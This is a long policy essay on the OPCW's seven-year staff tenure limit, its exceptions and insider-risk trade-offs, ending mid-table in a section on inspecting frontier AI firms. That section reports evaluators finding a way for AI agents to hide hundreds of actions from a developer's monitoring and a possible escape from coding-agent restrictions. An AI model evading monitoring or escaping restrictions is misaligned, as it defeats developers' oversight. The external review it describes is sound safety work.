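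The turnover target alone would not have achieved that. If one-seventh of the staff had left each year at random, about 40% of those present at the start of 2003 would have remained six years later, since (6/7)⁶ is roughly 0.40. The Director-General had to choose mostly veterans to leave, and they knew the work best.

The Conference said it was going slowly to protect the OPCW's "financial stability and operational effectiveness". The financial worry was probably the cost of replacing people, because the OPCW pays for staff and their families to travel to The Hague and home again, and for shipping their furniture.

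In December 2006, in the OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006), the Conference moved the 2009 deadline to 29 April 2012 and dropped the 10% ceiling, describing the change as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The new date was also the treaty's final deadline for destroying declared chemical weapons, so the organisation could keep its experienced inspectors until the work that most needed them was due to be finished.

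The United States and Russia were both going to miss the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and in November 2011 the Conference again extended the Director-General's power to keep staff beyond seven years, this time until 29 April 2016. It repeated that this was a one-time measure that set no precedent, but it attached tighter terms (OPCW, 2011). The Director-General could use the power only for verifying and inspecting the destruction of weapons, and nobody who received an extension could serve more than ten years in all. An inspector who joined in April 2006 could complete ten years, but one who joined in April 2008 had to leave after eight, when the power expired.

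### Bringing inspectors back

With the extensions due to end, the Conference decided in December 2014 to let the Director-General rehire former inspectors for up to three years, on the terms in the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014). A full year had to pass between contracts. The Director-General could rehire only if no other qualified candidate with relevant experience was available, and rehired people could make up no more than 20% of the inspectors. The Conference ruled out treating this as a precedent for other categories of staff and set a review for 2017.

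The Conference then renewed the arrangement in 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024. By the latest renewal, the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), several terms had changed. The Conference still called rehiring "exceptional and interim", and the Director-General now had to consider promoting existing staff before looking outside. But the required break no longer had a minimum length, so on a literal reading a few weeks would be enough. The 20% ceiling now applied to authorised inspector posts instead of inspectors employed, which raises it when the OPCW is short of staff. With 100 authorised posts and only 80 filled, the ceiling is 20 instead of 16.

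In 2024 the Conference supported rehiring former inspectors because junior inspectors had gained too little experience during the pandemic, when there were fewer inspections, and because 35 inspectors had reached the end of their tenure in 2023. It also wanted returning inspectors to teach. The OPCW's vacancy notice, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, listed coaching and passing on knowledge as part of each person's work plan. Applicants had to be able to serve the full three years before reaching retirement age, and they could serve no more than three years regardless of previous service.

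### The dispute of 2023

By 2023 the secretariat and most governments wanted more flexibility for all professional staff. The 2023 effort followed others, including talks led by the ambassadors of Uruguay and Australia between 2020 and 2022, which covered similar ideas but did not change the policy. Gordon and Ward Neiman held five meetings between 25 September and 14 November and found that the great majority of delegations would accept modest amendments.

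One proposal was to let the Director-General extend a few people's contracts beyond seven years, twelve months at a time, and governments came close to agreement on it fairly quickly. Talks failed on the other proposal, which was to let former staff return after a substantial break. Some delegations, which Gordon and Ward Neiman did not identify, feared that this "might further disadvantage under-represented regions" and added that the OPCW could already rehire inspectors. The secretariat replied that without a general rule it would have to keep using that special arrangement.

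The fear had a reasonable basis. Former staff come disproportionately from western countries, and they would have an advantage over newcomers at interview because they have already done the job. Every post they won would be one fewer for a first-time candidate from a country with nobody on the staff.

If 20 posts were open to former staff at any time and each returner stayed for seven years, returners would fill about three vacancies a year (20 ÷ 7). That is a small number, but it may matter to a country waiting for its first appointment. Rehiring could also help Africa and Latin America keep people they had struggled to place, because the seven-year limit removes experienced Zimbabwean and Brazilian inspectors as well as British ones. This would depend on the Director-General choosing returners with geography in mind, and the objectors would have had to trust her to do so.

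The co-facilitators removed rehiring from the draft, and the Conference adopted the rest on 30 November 2023 (OPCW, 2023). The Director-General can grant one-year extensions, up to three years beyond the seven-year limit, for at most 10 posts at any time. The case must be exceptional, a specific function or project must need continuity, and the person must have an outstanding record, including in sharing knowledge with colleagues. Senior managers are also eligible. The Conference adopted the Action Plan on Geographical Representation on the same day, which probably made the extensions easier to accept.

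Rehiring came up again a year later, when New Zealand and Mexico circulated a paper to the Conference in November 2024. The Conference agreed to leave the decision to the much smaller Executive Council, which approved the scheme on 6 March 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General can now name a limited number of posts for which former staff may compete alongside everyone else. They should normally have been away for at least three years, though she can waive this if she needs more candidates. Those hired get a second term of up to seven years, which cannot be extended, and nobody can return this way twice. No more than 20 posts can be filled this way at one time.

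The three-year break meets some of the objection, since a vacancy must at least be open to outsiders and a departing official cannot return directly to her old job. It also creates a problem that the Council did not address. Someone who leaves in 2026 and returns in 2029 needs work in between, quite possibly at a chemical company. She may then inspect that company or its competitors. The decision does not regulate what former staff may do during the break or require anyone to check on it when they apply.

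### The longest possible service

The figures in the last column of this table assume that a person served the full seven years before using an exception.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Ceiling on numbers | Longest total service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit | Nearly all professional staff | None | 7 years |
| Transitional extensions, 2003–2012 | Staff under the limit | 10% of the 1999 number from 2009, dropped in 2006 | About 15 years |
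| Extensions for destruction work, 2011–2016 | Staff verifying or inspecting destruction | None | 10 years |
| Rehiring of inspectors, since 2014 | Former inspectors | 20% of inspector posts | 10 years |
| One-year extensions, since 2023 | Staff under the limit, including senior managers | 10 posts | 10 years |
| General rehiring, since 2025 | Former staff, for designated posts | 20 posts | 14 years |
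| Exemption from the limit | Local General Service staff and linguists | None | No fixed maximum |

Someone who joined when the treaty took effect in April 1997 and stayed until the transitional power expired in April 2012 would have served 15 years. On paper, that person could then have been rehired as an inspector for three more, because the length of earlier service made no difference.

The current exceptions can also be combined, because the 2025 decision does not exclude former officials who have already had an extension. For example, an analyst who joined in December 2016 and received all three extensions would reach seven years at the end of November 2023 and leave in late 2026 after ten years. If she returned at the end of 2029 for a full second term, she would finish in 2036 with 17 years' service. It is less clear whether a rehired inspector could later use the general scheme as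 well. The Conference made the three-year inspector contracts "not subject to any further prolongation or recurrence", which seems to exclude a second such contract but may not exclude rehiring through an ordinary competition.

Few people will serve close to 17 years, and the caps on how many people can use the exceptions matter more. The Inspectorate had 89 professional and senior staff in 2022. If it has about that many inspector posts, the 20% rule allows 17 rehired inspectors. With 10 extensions and 20 other returners, up to 47 people could work under an exception at once, in a secretariat that had 392 fixed-term staff of all grades. Their share of the posts subject to the limit would be higher. In 2003, by contrast, the OPCW planned to have nobody in this position within seven years.

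### The reviews due in 2026

Two of the exceptions were due for review late in 2026. The Conference had committed to reviewing the rehiring of inspectors at its thirty-first session, which TASS reported would run from 23 to 27 November. The Executive Council was to evaluate the one-year extensions after their first three years in force, which ended on 30 November, and then advise the Conference. The general rehiring scheme is due for review at the Council's 116th session in 2027.

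No outcome of the 2026 reviews appears to have been published. In October 2024 the Council recommended renewing the inspector scheme, and the Conference followed in November, so the Council might have made a similar recommendation at its October 2026 session. *OPCW institutional documents*, an academic catalogue from the Sussex Harvard Information Bank, lists that session's first and third decisions, on the 2027 budget and an agreement with Ireland. The second decision, which could concern tenure or something else, is not among the newest entries, but the catalogue includes a warning that it is incomplete.

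The Director-General can probably keep rehiring inspectors until the Conference tells her to stop, because the Conference set a date for reviewing that scheme but no expiry date. For the power to grant one-year extensions, the Council has to recommend "extension, modification, or non-renewal", which suggests that the power lapses unless it is renewed.

### Seven years at other inspectorates

During the 2023 talks, several delegations and the secretariat pointed to the IAEA and the CTBTO as similar non-career organisations. The Conference then noted that comparable bodies apply their tenure limits more flexibly but still do not offer general careers.

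The IAEA and the CTBTO's preparatory commission also normally limit professional staff to seven years. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, but it gives longer contracts to some of those it wants to keep. Olli Heinonen, a Finnish nuclear inspector, joined in 1983, became head of the safeguards department and left in 2010 after 27 years, longer than any of the OPCW's exceptions would have allowed. The CTBTO's commission allows exceptions to retain essential expertise or institutional memory.

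The comparison with the IAEA helped those who wanted a looser rule at the OPCW, but the two agencies' inspectors do different work. IAEA inspectors return to many of the same nuclear sites year after year, so someone who remembers a plant's pipework from a decade ago is unusually valuable. An OPCW inspector visiting industry may never see the same factory twice. Expertise in shells and nerve agents is more comparable to the IAEA inspectors' knowledge of sites, since hardly anyone outside governments acquires it, and the Conference has tried hardest to keep that expertise.

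The OPCW's members also limit the number of posts that can be excepted, so a government can check in the annual report whether the Director-General has stayed within the limits. This seems a good arrangement for an organisation whose members do not trust one another very much. The OPCW recorded that the Council considered the report covering 2024 in July 2025.

### What a tribunal can do

Staff who lose their posts can go to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, as Whelan could. Their prospects depend on when they leave. In its general case law, the tribunal gives the head of the organisation wide discretion over whether to renew a fixed-term contract. But it will overturn a refusal if the head ignored the proper procedure, got the facts or the law wrong, or acted for an improper purpose, as UNESCO's head did with Duberg.

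An OPCW inspector who loses her post in year four, after annoying a powerful government, could bring a case like Duberg's. At the seven-year limit she normally has nothing to contest, because the regulation ends her service without a decision by the Director-General. She might challenge a refusal to give her one of the ten extensions, but she would probably need evidence that the Director-General had ignored the criteria or acted in bad faith. The regulation excludes any expectation of renewal, and the Conference limited extensions to a very small number of exceptional cases.

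The seven-year limit did not apply to José Bustani of Brazil, the OPCW's first Director-General and the subject of the tribunal's best-known ruling on the organisation. The Conference voted to dismiss him in April 2002, about a year into his second term, at the urging of the United States. In July 2003 the tribunal held that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. It reasoned that officials become vulnerable to political pressure if governments can remove them at will, and that a limited term helps protect the independence of an organisation's head.

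Limited tenure protects independence best when nobody can shorten or extend the term, because an official who knows exactly when she will leave cannot win a longer contract by pleasing her superiors. OPCW contracts, however, come up for renewal two or three times within the seven years, and since 2023 the Director-General has also been able to offer a few staff an eighth, ninth and tenth year, one at a time. A single seven-year contract, with dismissal only for misconduct or abolition of the post, would protect independence better. But the OPCW would then have to keep poor performers for the full term, which is presumably why the regulation relies on appraisals and short contracts.

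### The reasons on record

The governments that adopted and amended the seven-year limit have given reasons other than security for it. It can be mistaken for a security measure because it ends each inspector's access.

The Conference's decisions of 2003, 2014, 2023 and 2024, and the Council's of 2025, all start from the OPCW's status as a non-career organisation and repeat the treaty's wording on competence and geography. They give expertise, continuity and readiness for inspections as reasons for exceptions. The recent ones also mention gender balance, which has been in the staff regulations since 2018. The decisions of 2006 and 2011 contain hardly any reasoning. None of the seven mentions confidentiality, espionage or the risk that long-serving staff will accumulate secrets.

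Regulation 4.4 does not mention secrets either. The secrecy rule in Regulation 1.6 applies to all staff regardless of length of service. Delegates may have raised protecting secrets as a reason for the limit while negotiating the OPCW's rules between 1993 and 1999, and a clear statement from those years would strengthen the case that it was one. The resulting regulations show no sign of such a discussion, and their preamble reaffirms only the treaty paragraph on competence, geography and keeping the staff small.

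Keeping the staff small may be the best clue to the limit's purpose. In 1999 the OPCW's largest task was to watch governments destroy their chemical weapons, which was supposed to end. An organisation that expects to shrink has good reason not to promise anyone a career. Regular departures also free up posts, which matters to the many member states with no nationals on the staff. Neither purpose requires the limit to apply to a clerk from The Hague, so together they explain the exemptions much better than a concern for secrets would.

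The Conference has also asked the Director-General to have rehired inspectors mentor their colleagues, cross-train them and contribute to technical databases, and it described inspectors' experience as one of the organisation's core assets. An inspector can in principle teach a colleague how to spot a falsified batch record without revealing whose record it was, but the best lessons come from real plants, and a mentor who has seen forty of them will be tempted to use them as examples.

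## Whether limited tenure reduces insider risk, and what it costs in expertise

The governments that set the OPCW's seven-year limit gave no security reason for it, but it can still protect secrets. Officials lose access to files when they leave, and a spy in the secretariat would have seven years to work instead of thirty. The secretariat also loses its best inspectors after seven years, so it matters how much protection the limit gives.

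### The security argument

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access will misuse secrets or let them slip. To defend a tenure limit as a protection against it, one needs three premises:

1. The longer officials serve, the more likely they are to betray secrets, or the more damage they can do.
2. The danger from an official ends when he or she leaves.
3. The newcomer who fills the post is no riskier than the person who left it.

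If former officials can still do harm, a tenure limit moves part of the danger outside the organisation, where it has less control. If newcomers are riskier than the people they replace, the limit also adds some risk by bringing in more of them. If risk and potential damage stay level throughout a career, there is no security reason to prefer an official in her third year to one in her tenth.

### An invented secretariat with 140 posts

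In a hypothetical secretariat of 140 posts, everyone serves exactly to the limit and the same number of people leave every year. Each of them has signed a secrecy undertaking that lasts five years after departure, as at the OPCW.

| | Seven-year limit | Fourteen-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| People with access at any time | 140 | 140 |
| Departures each year, and recruits | 20 | 10 |
| Former staff still within the five years | 100 | 50 |
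| Average service of those in post | 3.5 years | 7 years |

Halving the tenure limit halves the time that current staff have had access to files, but it also doubles the number of people who have recently left. The number of people with access at any one time stays the same.

For serving staff, the expected number of betrayals in a year is

(posts ÷ limit) × (risk in year 1 + risk in year 2 + … + risk in the last year)

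If the risk is 0.1% in every year of service, it adds up to 0.7% over seven years and 1.4% over fourteen. Multiplying by 20 people in each year of service, or by 10, gives 0.14 betrayals a year under both limits. The limit changes the result only if the risk changes with service:

| Yearly risk for one official (invented) | Betrayals per decade, seven-year limit | Betrayals per decade, fourteen-year limit |
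|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.02% in the first year, rising by 0.02 points each year | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.3% in each of the first two years, then 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Former staff add to these figures. If each person who left in the past five years has a 0.05% chance a year of betraying a secret, the seven-year limit adds 0.5 betrayals a decade and the fourteen-year limit adds 0.25. The shorter limit is then slightly worse if risk stays constant over a person's service, but it would still be much better if risk rose steeply with length of service.

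The limit might also reduce the damage from each betrayal, because an inspector who has visited plants for twelve years can reveal more than one who has visited them for two. If secrets are measured in inspector-years, serving staff hold 490 under the seven-year limit (140 × 3.5) and 980 under the fourteen-year limit (140 × 7), so the shorter limit halves what a serving official could betray on average. But recent leavers hold 700 under either limit, because the shorter one produces 100 leavers with seven years each and the longer one produces 50 with fourteen.

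That calculation assumes that secrets keep their value and that inspectors remember them. If a firm's process data loses its value after about five years, someone who leaves after fourteen years knows little more that is useful than someone who leaves after seven, and the shorter limit puts twice as many former inspectors on the job market. The calculation also applies better to inspectors than to analysts. An analyst in The Hague who can open a whole region's declarations in her first month could do most of the possible damage in her first year, and need-to-know access would limit that damage much better than a tenure limit.

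### Does the risk grow with service?

Two American studies of people who betrayed secrets are relevant, although neither measures length of service. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses published sources to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage and related offences in that period. The ages at which they began varied over time, so they don't clearly show that risk grows with service. More than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30, which Herbig attributed to an influx of young military personnel, many of whom failed as spies. Of those who began after 1990, 51% were 40 or older and only 16% were in their twenties.

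Age is a poor guide to length of service. Benjamin Bishop was 59 when he began an affair with a Chinese graduate student and started passing her American defence secrets. He had recently retired from a career in the US Army and was working as a contractor, so it is unclear whether to count him as a veteran or a newcomer.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking material from the US Defense Department without permission. On average, they were 35 when they began taking it. Only nine had sought a particular job in order to steal, so most people who betray an employer seem to change after they join. This loosely fits the case for limited tenure, since people need time to change. But for 20 of the 83, a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision, and setbacks can come in the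 second year as easily as in the twelfth.

Both studies cover only offenders, so they cannot show that risk rises with length of service. Researchers would also need to know how many people with access had served two, ten or twenty years, and what share of each group turned to spying. If half of all cleared staff are over 40, half the spies would be expected to be over 40 even if age made no difference. The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Aldrich Ames had been at the CIA for 23 years when he began selling secrets, and a seven-year limit would have removed him long before. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, enlisted in 2007 and sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, so no plausible limit would have stopped her.

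A tenure limit is more useful against spies who go undetected for a long time. Jaros and colleagues could determine how long the spying lasted in 79 of their cases. Thirty-two people were active for two years or less, and a seven-year limit would seldom have stopped them early. Eleven others were active for more than ten years.

Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes through a fellow student in the mid-1980s and trained her in Cuba in March 1985. She joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency later that year, became its top official on Cuba, and reported to Havana until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. A seven-year limit would have put her out of the agency by 1992, before she had done most of her spying. Cases like hers are the strongest argument for a limit as a security measure. They make up a small share of known spies, but they may be the most harmful ones, since they had years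 to rise to better access. Cuba could have tried to place someone else, but it would have had to find another recruit like her.

### What leavers take with them

The danger can continue after an official leaves. Herbig lists 62 people who held no security clearance when they began spying. Many passed on unclassified information or worked with an accomplice who had access, but at least six relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs.

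One of the six was Ronald Pelton, who went bankrupt and left the US National Security Agency in 1979 after 14 years. In January 1980 he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and he later told the KGB how the US Navy was tapping a Soviet undersea cable. He carried no documents but was sentenced to life in prison. Jaros and colleagues could establish how 45 of their offenders removed material, and 10 had memorised it. An inspector who has read three years of batch records could also take information out this way.

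Former staff can also do damage through computer systems, though employers can do more to prevent this. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005), the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 insider attacks on employers' systems. Most of the attackers were former employees with a grievance, and only 43% had authorised access at the time. Closing every account on the day someone leaves would prevent much of this sabotage, which is a different risk from the theft of secrets.

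CERT's researchers also reported that many of the employees they studied who stole information took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. *The Insider Threat*, by the corporate investigations firm Kroll, describes the typical case of Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola from 1998 to 2007. In 2006, while on medical leave, she accepted a job with a Chinese competitor, then returned to work at Motorola. Customs officers stopped her at Chicago's O'Hare airport in February 2007 with more than a thousand company documents and a one-way ticket to Beijing. She was sentenced to four years in prison.

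A seven-year limit would have ended Jin's job in 2005, before the theft, but she would then have needed a new employer who valued her knowledge of Motorola's technology. Under a limit, every official has to make the same search by a fixed date. In the hypothetical secretariat, 20 people a year are looking for new jobs while they still have access to files, compared with 10 under the longer limit.

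Unlike most private employers, the OPCW knows in advance when an inspector will leave. It could reduce her access in her last six months and watch for unusual copying. But it also wants her to spend those months handing over her work and teaching her successor. She needs the files for this, so reducing her access would make the handover harder.

### Are newcomers safer?

If insider risk stays level or falls with length of service, each extra recruit is an extra chance of hiring the wrong person. In the study by Jaros and colleagues, only nine people (11%) took a job in order to steal, so infiltration seems fairly rare, at least among those who get caught. Still, a government that wants to place an agent in the invented secretariat has 20 vacancies a year to aim at instead of 10. The office that checks recruits also has to check twice as many people, and would probably check each one less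 carefully.

Turnover may also make betrayal harder to notice. In 32 of the 83 Defense Department cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of these someone reported it. In the sabotage cases, 80% of the attackers had behaved unusually at work beforehand. These figures exaggerate how easy it is to spot a spy or saboteur, because small oddities stand out once a person is known to be guilty. But colleagues can recognise a change only in someone they have known for a while. Under a seven-year limit, colleagues have served three and a half years on average, and some have only just arrived.

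The case for limited tenure as a protection against deliberate betrayal is weak. It depends mainly on the few long-running spies and on secrets that stay valuable for decades. The OPCW handles some secrets of that kind, such as methods of making nerve agent, so limited tenure has some value there. For most industrial secrets, the limit probably makes little difference or shifts the risk from serving staff to former staff.

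### Auditors, bank examiners and bias

Long service might also make inspectors too friendly with the people they inspect. Governments have the same worry about auditors, whom companies pay to check their accounts. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, and EU law normally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. American bank regulators generally reassign the lead examiners at the largest banks after about five years.

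Research on auditors gives less support than one might expect to the worry that long-serving inspectors become too lenient. In the early 2000s, American accounting researchers compared companies that had published fraudulent accounts with similar companies that had not. Fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's engagement, and the researchers found no clear increase under long-serving auditors. A new auditor knows the business less well and is easier to deceive. The comparison has flaws, since a company planning a fraud may change its auditor first, and the researchers studied audit firms, whose individual partners change anyway. But it shows that limiting tenure to make checks tougher can also make them less informed.

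The rules for auditors and examiners also differ from the OPCW's. An examiner who has spent five years at one bank moves to another, and the regulator keeps her skills, whereas an OPCW inspector who reaches the limit has to leave the organisation. If the worry is that inspectors become attached to the people they inspect, the Director-General can change their assignments. Inspectors of the chemical industry seldom return to a plant, so the danger is greater in long investigations such as the one in Syria, where a few experts may deal with the same officials for years. Rotating those teams would address the danger without dismissing anyone.

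### The departures of 2023

The OPCW expected its largest recent loss of experience. In November 2022, in the decision that renewed the rehiring of inspectors, the Conference noted that 21 inspection team leaders would reach the tenure limit during 2023. It projected a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024. The Conference's November 2024 decision reported that 35 inspectors had left in 2023, including the 21 team leaders it had forecast.

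The Inspectorate had 89 professional and senior posts in early 2022. If departures were spread evenly, a seven-year limit would remove about 13 people a year (89 ÷ 7). In 2023 it removed nearly three times as many, equal to almost two-fifths of those posts.

An earlier exception to the limit may have caused the bunching. Someone who reached seven years in 2023 must have joined in about 2016. The special power to keep destruction experts longer expired in April 2016, so a group of veterans probably left around then, and their replacements served their seven years together. If so, the extensions delayed the departures and concentrated them. The people who replaced the 35 will reach the limit in about 2030, unless the secretariat staggered their starting dates or gives some of them extensions.

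The pandemic made the departures more damaging, because there were so few inspections from 2020 to 2022 that too few new inspectors got enough fieldwork to be promoted. An inspector who joined at the start of 2020 spent three of her seven years in that period. An organisation without a tenure limit could have let her catch up later, but the OPCW counted those years towards her seven. One-year extensions might have kept a few team leaders, but they came into force only on 30 November 2023, when most of the 35 had probably left.

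Something similar may happen again, though probably on a smaller scale. TASS (2026) reported that the pause in operations over unpaid dues would cover every division of the secretariat from 1 December. If it lasts, newer inspectors will once more lose field time they cannot make up.

In the invented secretariat, a tenure limit reduces expertise even without a pandemic or bunching. Suppose an inspector needs two years to become fully useful and four to lead a team.

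| | Seven-year limit | Fourteen-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff still learning (under two years) | 40 | 20 |
| Staff able to lead (four years or more) | 60 | 100 |
| Years each leader can give | 3 | 10 |

The two-year and four-year figures are guesses, and an army chemist who joins at 45 may need much less time. But the pattern would be similar with other figures, because people take just as long to learn under a shorter limit and have less time left to use what they have learned.

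### How much has the OPCW suffered?

OPCW bodies have become more critical of the limit. In 2013 the treaty's third review conference stressed that the organisation should remain the "global repository of knowledge and expertise" on carrying out the treaty. In 2017 the OPCW Executive Council described rehiring as "a critical requirement to ensure continuity" among inspectors. By 2023 the Conference acknowledged, in the OPCW decision on extensions, that the tenure policy might limit the secretariat's ability to do its job.

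In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the Director-General reported that the seven-year limit on service made it hard to keep a balance of technical specialities and plan for succession. He said it also affected inspector training and the help the OPCW gives member states.

The note lists the training a new inspector needs, which gives some idea of the cost of replacing one. Eleven new inspectors completed their initial training during the year it covers. Inspectors also need separate training with live chemical agents, which that year meant travelling to Slovakia or Serbia, and renewable certificates for some equipment. The secretariat pays for all this again each time an inspector leaves, and a specialist in, say, radiographic testing of munitions will use the training for at most seven years.

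This evidence comes mostly from people with an interest in the answer, since a Director-General would like more freedom to keep good staff and the staff would like to stay. None of the decisions gives the number of failed inspections, or of mistakes that a more experienced team would have avoided. Gordon and Ward Neiman, who led the 2023 talks, mention a secretariat briefing on the policy's effects but give no figures. The 2025 note also concluded that the secretariat had maintained its readiness for a challenge inspection throughout the year. So the limit has made the work harder, but nobody has shown publicly that it has made the inspections worse.

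Outsiders' assessments are more mixed. Trapp's *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (2015) reviewed the operation that removed Syria's declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014. The secretariat had hired him as a consultant and commented on his conclusions before he finished. His evidence included questionnaire answers from 54 current and former staff and interviews with 33. He credited much of the mission's success to the staff's dedication and experience, and warned that many who had led it had left or soon would.

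Trapp found that the organisation had lost depth in several key areas because of its rigid design and a decline in routine inspections. He did not blame the tenure limit. Sixteen years of routine work had also produced a culture unsuited to a war zone, even though most staff subject to the limit had been replaced at least once in that time. The mission took place while the Director-General could still keep destruction experts for up to ten years, so its success is weak evidence of how an organisation with a strict seven-year limit would have coped.

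*Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) was more positive about the organisation's flexibility, concluding that the OPCW had adapted well to a changing world. It had done so with the tenure limit and its exceptions in place. The study, written for the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch research centre, drew on documents and interviews with diplomats, officials and outside experts, and received a grant from the OPCW secretariat.

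The work has also changed since governments adopted the limit. Arias (2025), in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, recalled that some of those involved in negotiating the treaty expected the secretariat to close or shrink drastically once states had destroyed their declared stockpiles. States finished destroying them in 2023. Arias argued that smaller laboratories and automated plants now make illegal production much harder to detect, because fewer people have to know about it. If he is right, inspectors need more skill than before and the secretariat will need skilled inspectors permanently, so the limit suits it less well than it would if the organisation were winding down.

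### Experience at the IAEA

In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that the IAEA faced a staffing crisis because many of its inspectors and safeguards managers were due to retire within five years. This was partly a result of long careers, since the IAEA keeps some staff far longer than the OPCW does, and people who had joined together were reaching retirement age together. Long service therefore postpones a sudden loss of knowledge but does not prevent it, and may make the loss larger, because a retiring inspector can take thirty years of experience with her.

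For the OPCW, the timing of departures matters as well as the length of service. An organisation that loses 13 inspectors every year can train 13 replacements a year and pair each with a more experienced colleague. But if it loses 5 one year and 35 the next, it has too few experienced inspectors left to train the replacements.

In 2023 Iran removed a few enrichment specialists, which weakened inspections there even though the IAEA still had plenty of other inspectors. This gives a rough idea of what losing expertise to tenure limits can mean. The comparison overstates the damage from ordinary departures, because Iran chose whom to remove, whereas departures under a tenure limit are not targeted. But a limit applies even when the person leaving is the only one who knows a particular site.

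### What turnover gives back

Supporters of the limit can reasonably reply that new recruits bring recent science. A chemist hired in 1997 would not necessarily be an expert on the dangers Arias lists (drones, 3D printing and software that designs chemicals). However, existing staff can learn new techniques, and the secretariat already retrains its inspectors regularly. The argument is stronger for fields that barely existed when the current staff were students.

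The tenure limit may also stop a group of veterans from running the secretariat for its own convenience, or from becoming loyal to one another instead of to the treaty. This is plausible, and it might help with a dispute like Douma, where a newcomer with no stake in an old report could more easily reopen the question. The auditors suggest some caution, since newcomers are easier to mislead. There seems to be no evidence either way from the OPCW itself.

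Former inspectors also take their knowledge home. An inspector who returns to Kenya after seven years can help her government write accurate declarations and prepare companies for visits, and a country with little chemical industry may have no other way to acquire that skill. A tenure limit spreads these people across more countries. With one, the invented secretariat sends home 20 inspectors a year instead of 10. This benefits the treaty, which depends on 193 governments doing their part properly.

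Supporters of limited tenure can reasonably claim that it spreads expertise or that it protects secrets, but each claim weakens the other. Spreading expertise relies on former inspectors using what they learned, and an inspector who goes home knowing how to check a material balance also remembers a German plant's figures. She and her government may not be careful to separate the skill from the secrets.

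Rehiring former staff restores some of the lost expertise. In a 2025 note, the Director-General credited rehired inspectors with a "noticeable positive impact", mainly because they shared their knowledge with colleagues. The note gave no measurements, and the rehired inspectors would probably have done well under any system, since the secretariat had picked people with strong records. Better evidence may appear before the 2027 review, because the Conference has asked for a yearly assessment of how much knowledge they pass on, and the OPCW's 2025 decision on general rehiring requires yearly reports on how the extra flexibility affects performance.

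Rehiring does much less for security, because nobody supervises former staff during the break, whereas an official who stayed for ten years would have been under the staff rules throughout. Extending a few people's contracts is therefore a safer way to keep expertise than letting them go and hiring them back. But the OPCW now allows twice as many people to return under the general scheme as it allows to stay on.

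## The secrets of AI firms and who inspects them today

Outsiders now inspect AI models as well as weapons plants and nuclear sites. Government institutes and non-profit groups test models from frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable ones. They check whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether it might act against its developer's intentions. In the autumn of 2026, two of the firms gave some of these testers places inside their offices. There are also proposals for an international secretariat to do the work. How much it could borrow from the OPCW depends on what its inspectors would learn and who could do the job.

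### What an AI inspector might learn

To train a model, an AI firm uses thousands of specialised chips to run huge amounts of text and practice tasks through it and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights are among the most valuable things the firm owns. A large model may have a trillion of them, too many for anyone to memorise, but they would fit on a portable drive. An inspector with the wrong access could copy them, or tell a thief how the firm guards them.

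Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the firm's permission and remove its refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. Foreign governments and criminals would probably want the weights more than a rival firm would, since a rival could hardly sell a stolen model openly. The weights lose commercial value quickly because better models keep appearing. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the best models anyone could download trailed the best closed ones by only about three months on average. A stolen model stays dangerous for longer, since one that can find flaws in old software will still be able to do so in three years.

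Training methods are much easier to remember. An engineer can recall that one mix of practice tasks worked and that another wasted a month of computing. The same is true of a model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withholds architecture even from the evaluators with the most access, because they may also work for other companies.

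A rough calculation shows how long a training method might stay valuable. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. If that pace holds, a secret method gives its owner a lead of

months of lead = 8 × log₂(factor by which it cuts computing)

A method that halves the computing needed gives a firm a lead of about eight months. One that cuts it to a quarter gives about sixteen months, and one that saves 30% gives about four. These figures come from an estimate that covers 2012 to 2023 and has a wide margin of error. Some of the progress came from firms hiring each other's staff, so better secrecy would lengthen the lead. Still, few methods are likely to stay valuable for five years.

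Compute plans set out how many chips a firm will have, where and when. An inspector could remember them after one meeting, and rivals, investors, chip suppliers and governments could use them. They stop being secret when the firm announces the data centre or satellite pictures show it. News of an unreleased capability is even easier to remember, because it may be a single sentence. It loses much of its value on the day of release, but until then it could affect share prices, or a foreign government could learn from it that a rival country's companies can do something its own cannot.

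Inspectors also learn about security weaknesses, sometimes by discovering them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. They found a way for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. For a few weeks, these two outsiders had information that would have been very useful to an attacker and quick to pass on. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

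| Secret | Can someone remember it? | How long it stays valuable | Who would want it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Months commercially, years for misuse | Foreign governments, criminals |
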